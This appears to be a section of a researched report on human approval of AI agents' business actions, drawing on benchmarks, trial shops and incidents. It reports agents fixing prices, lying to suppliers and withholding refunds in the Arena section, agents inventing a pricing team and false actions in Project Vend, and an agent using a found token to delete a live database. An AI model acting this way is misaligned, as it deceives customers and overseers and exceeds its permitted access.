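| A due refund refused | $40 | $3.20 | No |
| A request left unfinished | $2.50 | $0.20 | No |

The same score can therefore mean losses that differ by a factor of 24. The wrongful refusals in the last column are the greater problem for a shop that relies on approval. Reviewers see only the refunds that the agent proposes, so they never see the customers it wrongly turns away. To catch those cases, the shop has to review refusals too, or give customers an easy way to appeal to a person.

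Yao and colleagues sort failures by cause instead. Of the 36 failures caused by GPT-4o, 55% involved the agent entering a wrong detail in a tool call or giving the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it made a wrong decision, and in 19% it completed only part of a request that had several parts. Any of these can cost the shop or the customer money. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange two items and the agent exchanged only one. The policy allows a single exchange per order, so the customer could no longer exchange the other.

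A business can get the missing breakdown by building a small version of the test from its own policy and 200 past refund claims, including some known frauds. An extra refund in the final database means the agent wrongly granted a claim, while a missing one means it either refused the claim or didn't finish the request, and the business can read the conversation to tell which. At the price Yao and colleagues paid in 2024, about $0.61 per conversation, running each claim eight times would cost about $980. The results would show which kinds of claim the agent always gets right and which it should pass to a clerk.

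### A year of running a vending machine

Refund tasks end after one conversation, but a stock order that looks sensible can turn out to be a mistake months later. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built Vending-Bench to test agents over longer periods. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent manages stock, places orders, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers can ask for refunds.

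*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which the agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of fees. Payments are irreversible, and no person is available to help. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages each.

Scores have roughly doubled since Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. TechFeed gives an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, which led the ranking in late July. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, more than five times Opus 5's average, but this figure doesn't come from a person's run.

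In long runs, an agent can turn a small misunderstanding into a serious failure. The original paper, *Vending-Bench* (2025), describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unable to stock its machine. It searched for emergency contacts, emailed imaginary executives about the collapse of the business and announced that it was closing. When charges continued, it wrote an urgent complaint about unauthorised fees. An approval gate on orders and prices would not have stopped any of this, because the agent was only sending emails. An alert for a day without sales would have brought in a person almost at once.

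A shop can't work out the error rate it needs for the break-even formula from a final balance, because the balance combines hundreds of orders and prices, and a good month can include several bad purchases. Comparing the agent with a simple rule is more useful. *AutoVend* (2026) does this for a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents it tested did worse than a rule-based inventory system.

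This result suggests that many shops should leave routine reorder quantities to a formula and use the language model for work such as reading suppliers' emails. A shop that lets the agent choose quantities can use the formula as a check. If the formula gives 480 boxes of coffee filters and the agent proposes 500, the order can go through, but an order for 5,000 should go to a buyer for review.

### Lies, price-fixing and withheld refunds

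In a competitive version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the round of July 24, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (The trade magazine Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attaches Opus 5's $11,182 to its account of this contest, but that was its average when it ran a business without rivals.)

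The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rivals across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

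Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs, about $1.42 per run, which is less than the price of one drink. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many customers deserved a refund, but an agent that refunds so little has probably refused some valid claims.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price. In another Andon Labs simulation, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

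Misconduct may increase earnings in this test, but the evidence is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors and also earned less. But according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who isn't an impartial source, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with honest tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. His account is reported in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). These models also differ in many ways besides honesty.

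The test encourages such behaviour, because only the final balance counts and the instructions stress profit. A shop that told its agent to treat customers fairly and obey competition law might see much less of it. But many firms will give an agent a profit target, and they would not have learned of this risk from Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

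Having a person approve each action would be a poor defence here. A price cut from $2.15 to $2.14 looks harmless in an approval queue, and the reviewer would have to read the agent's emails to learn about the agreement behind it. A refused refund never reaches the queue. A shop would do better to prevent its agent from contacting competitors and to have someone read a sample of the agent's messages to suppliers and customers each week.

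### Tests that vary how much a person takes part

Hardly any simulated tests vary how often an agent needs approval and compare its success with the number of interruptions. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It adapts 397 tasks from earlier tests, including 94 retail tasks, and runs each one with the agent alone and again with a person simulated by GPT-4.1, who could answer questions, give feedback, and approve or veto actions.

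The paper gives success rates and the share of failures that the person's involvement rescued. Together these also reveal how many tasks the agent completed alone but failed with a person involved:

| Agent (94 retail tasks) | Completed alone | Completed with a person | Rescued | Broken | Person's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 37 | 30 | 3 | 27% |
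| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 42 | 18 | 7 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 37 | 19 | 6 | 24% |

The person helped all four agents, but also seems to have made GPT-4.1 fail a quarter of the tasks it could do alone. Wu, Huang and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

The gains are also weak evidence about approval. In a retail task the customer has information that the agent needs, and the agent working alone couldn't ask for it. Much of the improvement may come from answers to simple questions, such as which item to return. The paper also reports that involving a person made agents safer by an average of 27 percentage points on 35 tasks that required authorisation. But it counts a run as safe if the agent took no protected action without approval, so this figure shows that agents asked more often when someone was there to ask. It doesn't measure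 whether the approvals were wise.

In the only comparison that separates levels of human involvement, gains shrank as involvement increased. On research tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13% alone to 67% with a person as an equal partner, and to 70% when the person volunteered information. Volunteering information doubled the person's share of the work, from 7% to 14%, and added one completed task out of 30.

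*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) explains why stepping in can backfire. In its tests, a language model predicts when an agent is about to fail and intervenes. Let p be the agent's failure rate, r the share of failures that intervention rescues, and s the share of successes that it disrupts. Intervention raises the success rate only if p × r > (1 − p) × s, or

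**p > s / (r + s)**

In a pilot with simulated household chores, intervention rescued 12% of failures and disrupted 56% of successes, so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, just above that threshold. On a set of questions that agents answered correctly 57% to 70% of the time, intervention never improved results and often made them worse.

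GPT-4.1's retail results give a rescue rate of 26% and a disruption rate of 25%, so a person's help increases the number of completed tasks only if the agent alone fails more than about 49% of them. GPT-4.1 failed 66% alone, so it benefited from the help. With the same two rates, an agent that failed only 10% of the time would gain about 3 tasks in every 100 and lose about 22. A better agent would probably be disrupted less often than that, but the models in *HAS-Bench* are much weaker than today's, and its gains may not apply to an agent that already completes 90% of retail tasks.

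### Whether agents stop to ask

An approval gate that depends on the agent's judgement works only if the agent asks for approval when it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and compared their choices with those of three computer-science students. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the scenarios where most of the students would not have, and held back in 19% of those where most would have acted. The figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were 20% and 29%. The students often disagreed with one another, so these are rough measures of good judgement.

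More worryingly, all ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out 48 of the tasks with tools than when they judged an action shown to them. This comparison doesn't depend on human labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 48% to 4%. The cause is uncertain because the two versions of the test differed in several ways, including whether the instructions mentioned permission. If a shop asks its agent "Would you check with me before refunding $500?", the answer is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

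The models did far better with explicit rules. Pochampally adapted 17 decisions from τ-bench's retail tasks so that a written rule settled whether to act or ask. Three models each answered correctly in all 68 of their calls. Those calls repeated the same 17 decisions, and even 68 independent successes would only put the error rate below about 4%. A shop should therefore write "ask before any refund above $50" instead of "ask when unsure", and have software enforce the limit in case the agent ignores it.

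### Customers who learn and reviewers who don't tire

Each τ-bench customer follows a fixed script and has no memory of earlier attempts, whereas real customers learn which claims get paid. Suppose an agent wrongly pays 40% of false claims that a parcel arrived empty, and such claims make up 1% of requests. The shop then pays false claims on 0.4% of requests. If word spreads and these claims grow to 10% of requests, the figure rises to 4%, even though the agent is no worse and would get the same score. The retail rules in τ-bench also depend mostly on facts in the database, such as whether an order was delivered, but a shop has to decide things the database can't show, such as whether the blender was really cracked.

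The simulations also measure losses incompletely. Vending-Bench subtracts the cost of a bad purchase from the agent's balance, but a failed τ-bench task lowers the score by the same amount whether the item cost $12 or $1,200. The τ-bench score also leaves out any future purchases lost when the agent turns a customer away.

The simulated person in *HAS-Bench* replies without delay and has no long queue of other requests. Real approvers have delays and backlogs, and may also suffer from approval fatigue. But a real manager may have private information that no script contains, so the simulation could also understate what a person adds.

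## What happens when firms let agents act: usage data, trial shops and customer service

Real deployments include the repeat customers and busy supervisors that simulations mostly leave out. Records from these deployments show how often people take part and what kinds of mistakes get through, but they rarely show what would have happened under a different approval rule.

### How often a person takes part

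Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build agents on its Claude models. A Claude model read each call in context and labelled it. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

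The 73% covers actions with any kind of human involvement, not only those that someone approved. It is also probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, the model's "no person involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labelled actions as involving a person when none was. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. The figures may also miss some involvement, because Anthropic can't see what its customers' own software does after a call. For example, a refund that looks automatic may still wait in a queue for a clerk.

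The low share of irreversible actions depends heavily on the kind of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most. A coding agent may read and edit dozens of files before it does anything lasting, but a refund agent that makes ten calls for each refund it pays would take an irreversible action in one call out of ten. The two percentages also don't show whether anyone was watching the 8,000 or so irreversible calls, which a shop would most want to know.

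People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where an agent is more likely to go wrong. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also give them harder tasks.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among fairly new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets these patterns as people moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

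This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent at the next prompt, so has little need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The analysis includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

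Interruptions are also a poor measure of caught mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns.

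Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The usage data can't settle this because they don't measure the harm done with or without such rules. The later experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence for Anthropic's view. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, which a clerk can't do with a refund.

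### A shop with a gate on only one side

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees asked for products and haggled over prices in the office chat system. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which added better tools, newer models and more machines.

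Claudius could look for goods and compare suppliers, but it had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to complete each purchase. It could set selling prices, offer discounts and give goods away without a person's involvement, and these decisions caused the losses. For example, if a customer asks for a metal cube and the supplier charges a normal price, a person has no reason to refuse the purchase. The shop loses money only later, when the agent sells the cube for less than it cost.

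Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a more extreme case from the company's seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, one agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, then persuaded the agent to let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000. The same agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders.

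The cash at risk was much smaller than these figures, because the agent had only about $1,000 in its account and could never have bought the truck. But a retailer can't always cancel its promises. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. A gate on purchases limits what a business spends but doesn't undo what the agent has already told the customer. A minimum price in the sales software would have stopped both the credits and the truck without using anyone's time.

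Human checks, where they existed, helped in some cases and caused trouble in others. A reviewer stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing the institute's language-processing algorithms for a customer who was pretending to have $1 million to spend. But Andon Labs' staff had to handle refunds manually, and when they were slow to respond one evening, an agent acting as the business's chief executive wrote a series of frantic notes about a payment "apocalypse" and created many pointless tasks. The queue models in this report cover the harm that delay does to the customer, but an agent that keeps running while it waits can also do damage. OpenAI's software avoids this by pausing the run until someone answers.

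Agents also made up reviews. When one of Andon Labs' founders asked who made sure prices were fair, an agent replied that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every change and gave four names, but the team did not exist. Another agent claimed to fill an online shopping cart and stop at the last button for a person to click, although it had no tool to do this. To find out whether people are approving actions, a firm should check the log of the software that enforces the approval gate rather than ask the agent.

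### A manager built on the same model

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets and announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could have a margin below 50%. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved.

The manager was nevertheless a lenient reviewer. It approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers generously and refused more than a hundred. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and in both cases the shop gave up all the revenue. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite its manager.

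A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is bad, since most of the requests could have been reasonable. The rise in refunds is more worrying because it suggests that refunds replaced discounts. Suppose a shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $12 each month. Cutting the discounts by 80% saves $160, but tripling the refunds costs an extra $240. The published ratios don't show whether Claudius's shop saved money overall, but a manager who tracks only discounts would report a success either way.

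Anthropic partly blames the fact that both agents ran on the same underlying model and so shared many weaknesses. An employee once proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager both supported the idea until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Like the person added to the automatic check in the earlier refund calculation, a second agent helps only if it misses different errors from the first. If Claudius misses 10% of the bad requests and an independent reviewer would stop half of those, 5% get through. If exactly the same stories fool the reviewer, 10% still get through, and the extra model adds cost without stopping any more bad requests.

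But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because Anthropic did not try a human manager or one built on another company's model. The manager also had revenue targets, which may have encouraged it to keep customers happy, and it discussed strategy with Claudius in a shared channel, sometimes all night. A reviewer on the same model might do better with a narrower job and independent information, such as the delivery record.

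The shop recovered, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, but it's unclear from the figures how much the manager or any other change contributed. Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The inventory system began showing what each item had cost, and the agent could collect payment before ordering. The agent also had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, a requirement Anthropic ranks among the most effective changes. Unwise discounts became less common because the instructions improved and employees grew tired of asking for them.

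The improved setup still had trouble with determined customers. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test versions from both phases, and they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Reporters looking for a story are more persistent than most shoppers, but a shop open to the public has to expect a few customers who are just as persistent.

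### A store and a café with AI managers

On April 10, 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave an agent named Luna a debit card. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was instructed to make a profit. It chose the products, set the prices and interviewed the staff.

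Accounts conflict on how much freedom Luna has. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told USA Today that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease. Moneywise quotes him but adds that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. An SFGATE reporter, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that people had to "rubber stamp" any decision the agent made. Luna probably acts alone within limits and needs a person's approval for large orders, but none of these accounts gives the amount at which a person steps in.

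A spending limit would have missed most of the ordering mistakes, because the orders were odd but cheap. Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it kept ordering candles. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened the same month under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. According to the company's account of the first weeks, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

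A barista could have rejected the eggs in seconds, whereas someone at a head office might have approved them. The baristas' private information, in the sense used in the research on overrides, was simply that the café had no stove. Asking them about each order would be expensive, though. If a mistaken $40 order can't be returned, one order in ten is wrong and a barista catches 80% of the mistakes, each review prevents an average loss of $3.20, barely more than the $2.50 a review costs in the refund example. If the café places ten such orders a day and a barista checks them all in one list before they go out, the same few minutes prevent about $32 of loss.

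Some of these mistakes affected people outside the business. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change a mistaken order. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Willison argues that in experiments like this, a person should approve outbound actions that affect others. The break-even formula leaves out these effects because it counts only the shop's own loss. If each mistaken order takes a supplier 20 minutes to correct, a shop could add the value of that time to L, both out of fairness and because suppliers may eventually refuse to deal with the shop.

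Human approval could not catch other failures, because the agent proposed no action to approve. In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. The agent proposed nothing during those months, until Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. The approval step worked once Luna made its recommendation, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

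Another Andon Labs agent had the same weakness when it bought conference supplies for about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A person approving purchases would have seen no requests for days, then a rush of urgent ones with no time to check them.

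Each of these failures has a safeguard that costs less than approving every purchase, or that works where approval would not:

| Failure | Would approval of each purchase have caught it? | A more direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs for a kitchen without a stove | Yes, if the reviewer knew the kitchen | Show baristas the day's order list |
| Staff supplies listed for sale | No | Keep supplies and merchandise in separate accounts |
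| Purchases recorded but never made | No | Match the agent's records with suppliers' confirmations |
| A forgotten attendance policy | No | Send a person a weekly list of late arrivals |

### What the shop's accounts show

The Star reported a loss of $13,000 within weeks of the opening. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left by September. Revenue over the five months was about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for running the agent. The agent therefore cost roughly $130 a day, enough to pay a clerk at $24 an hour for more than five hours.

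The balance can't include all of the shop's costs. If it fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, about $60,000 was spent from the account. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI bill to $20,000, which leaves $2,500 for stock, renovation and several employees' wages. Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, must be covering some of these costs separately, unless the landlord waived some rent. So the true loss is probably well above $40,000.

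Luna's markups may be holding back sales, according to etailment, which found it charging $48 for a book with a regular price of $25. An automatic comparison with publishers' prices would catch such markups. But the shop's revenue averaged $4,000 a month, which would not have covered the rent even if the stock had been free. Stricter approval of purchases could have reduced the losses but not made the business profitable, and a human owner might have failed with the same shop.

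The café's early figures were also weak. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported more than $5,700 in sales since the opening in mid-April, with less than $5,000 left of the original budget. Some of the spending must have gone on setup, so these figures don't show what the café loses in an ordinary month.

Petersson is far more positive about vending machines. According to Lichtenberg, he told a Fortune conference in June 2026 that he doubted people could do much better than the agent that ran the machine in Anthropic's office. Ten months earlier, his company had reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The models have improved since then, but Petersson sells this technology, and the interview gives no financial accounts to support his claim. He concedes that agents do best at running simple businesses and that shops and cafés are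 harder.

### A market without sign-off

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office market in which AI agents traded second-hand goods for 69 employees without asking them to approve the deals. Each employee told an agent what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated with one another and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods. On average, they rated the deals as fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

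Anthropic also ran three versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of them, it randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet employees rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

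Sign-off would probably not have corrected these prices. Someone who still considers $38 fair after selling a broken bike would most likely have approved that price beforehand, because nothing on the screen shows that another agent could get $65. Even a reviewer who recovered the full $2.68 on every sale would save barely more than the $2.50 that a review costs in the refund example. The money would be better spent on a second quote from a stronger model.

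One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would have caught the mistake at once, without any expertise, if he had seen the deal before it closed. For small purchases like this, an agent could ask for approval only above a certain price, or the buyer could have a day to cancel.

The participants also had less reason to deceive the agents than strangers would. They were colleagues who had volunteered, Anthropic had given them the money, and the median price was $12. Anthropic says in a footnote that the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed.

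### Customer service on a larger scale

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is one of the best-known examples of automated customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. The assistant's work included refunds and returns. Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. It also said that repeat enquiries fell by 25% and that customers resolved their problems in less than two minutes, down from 11.

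These are the company's own figures, and the comparison of times can mislead because an assistant that passes difficult cases to people keeps the quick ones. Suppose employees used to spend five minutes on two-thirds of requests and 23 minutes on the rest, an average of 11. If the assistant now handles the easy requests in two minutes, it saves three minutes on each, not the nine implied by the old average. The employees' average meanwhile rises to 23 minutes, although they work as fast as before.

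A fall in repeat enquiries is just as hard to interpret. Customers stop writing when the assistant solves their problem, but also when they give up. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds, the shop may hear again from only 30 of those customers, and a measure based on repeat contacts would count the other 70 cases as solved. To tell the difference, the shop would need to check a sample of closed cases, including some where the customer received nothing.

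In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Press accounts that describe this as a return to human service leave out that Klarna kept the assistant, which it claimed in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 full-time employees. The change made it easier for customers to escalate to a person when they wanted to. Unlike a gate on refunds, this can help customers whom an agent wrongly turns away.

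Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its plans more completely. In 2025 it announced 45 job cuts after introducing an automated voice system that, it said, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising and managers had to answer phones. The bank withdrew the cuts in August and admitted it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. A business can make the same mistake when deciding whether an agent needs human approval if it counts the requests the agent completes but not the calls that follow.

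The best field evidence concerns people who use AI advice. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers became both faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Customers also asked to speak to a manager less often.

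At that company, a person had to send every reply, so the arrangement resembles an approval step with a right to edit. But the study compared these workers with people who had no assistant. It shows that AI suggestions can make a worker more productive, but not whether the worker improved on what the AI would have sent alone. The small loss of quality among the most experienced workers is a reason to doubt that they always did. A shop choosing between a refund agent that needs approval and one that acts automatically would need a comparison of workers using AI with the AI alone.

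### Comparing two approval rules

None of the deployments in this section compared two approval rules side by side. Andon Market is a single shop, and Klarna's customers, software and staff all changed between announcements. Such records are useful for finding failures that nobody had thought to test for, such as an agent accepting its own credit as payment for more credit. They can't show how much money an approval gate saved or wasted, because nobody knows what the same agent would have done without it.

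A large retailer could test whether human approval reduces mistakes by randomly assigning customers to two groups. A clerk must approve each refund in one group, while the agent pays refunds without approval in the other. If 2% of the automatic refunds are wrong and clerks catch half of the mistakes, the retailer needs about 2,300 refunds in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 refunds a day, that takes a little over three weeks. Someone then has to check all 4,600 refunds, which costs about $9,200 at $2 per check.

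If the trial assigns customers to a rule, rather than individual refunds, a person whose claim a clerk rejects can't try again under the other rule. The retailer should also check a sample of refused claims in both groups and count complaints and later purchases, because refund totals don't show false blocks or annoyed customers. A three-week trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters because it would probably end without one, yet a single promotion like the $1 Happy Hour could cost more than a year of wrong refunds.

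## Failures in live systems, liability and legal duties to involve a person

Most of what firms know about disasters caused by automated systems comes from accounts written afterwards. In the best-documented cases, a fixed limit or a way to undo the action would have prevented more of the loss than having a person approve each action. The law rarely requires a person to approve an ordinary refund, order or price. The firm usually pays for a mistake whether or not an employee approved it.

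### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had written new code for the system that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a flag that had switched on an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last, where the flag still started Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled, turning 212 small customer orders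 into 4 million trades.

Nobody could have approved those trades individually, because they averaged about 1,500 a second. Knight had people monitoring its positions, and senior staff saw a large one building up when the market opened. But their screen sent no alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but staff generally didn't read emails of that kind. When the technology team intervened, it removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those too.

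A fixed limit that automatically stopped orders would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, and the loss was around 7% of their value. At the same rate, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and averted the event. That check would have been an approval gate on a system change, where one review covers millions of later actions, as with a batch of prices. Software that compares the code on all eight servers could make the same check without relying on a second technician's care.

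### Goods for a penny

On the evening of December 12, 2014, the pricing program RepricerExpress cut the prices of independent sellers' goods on Amazon's British site, some of them to one penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that the fault lasted about an hour. One video-game seller had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. The cause is uncertain. Fortune (2014) describes a loop in which the software repeatedly cut prices in response to its own cuts, but RepricerExpress had not publicly explained the fault when Channel 4 News covered it.

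Almost any reviewer would have rejected a video game priced at one penny. But the fault struck at seven on a Friday evening, when a reviewer might not have been available, and waiting for approval would slow down software that sellers use because it reacts to rivals faster than they can. Setting a minimum price takes less work than reviewing each change. The minimum should be enforced outside the repricing program, because a faulty program may ignore its own limits. It also needs to be high enough. Channel 4 News reports that the goods went on sale at "minimum prices", so some sellers may have had a minimum that was far too low.

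Cancelling orders prevented most of the losses. Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of the orders immediately and charged sellers nothing for them, but it could not cancel orders that sellers had already dispatched. According to Fortune, another seller cancelled everything that wasn't due for urgent shipping. A shop could allow time for cancellations by delaying dispatch for a few hours on any product whose price has just fallen by more than half. But cancelling orders can lower a seller's customer ratings, and the video-game seller reported an immediate drop.

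### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them.

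At first Crane had only a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to Railway's explanation in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to software requests.

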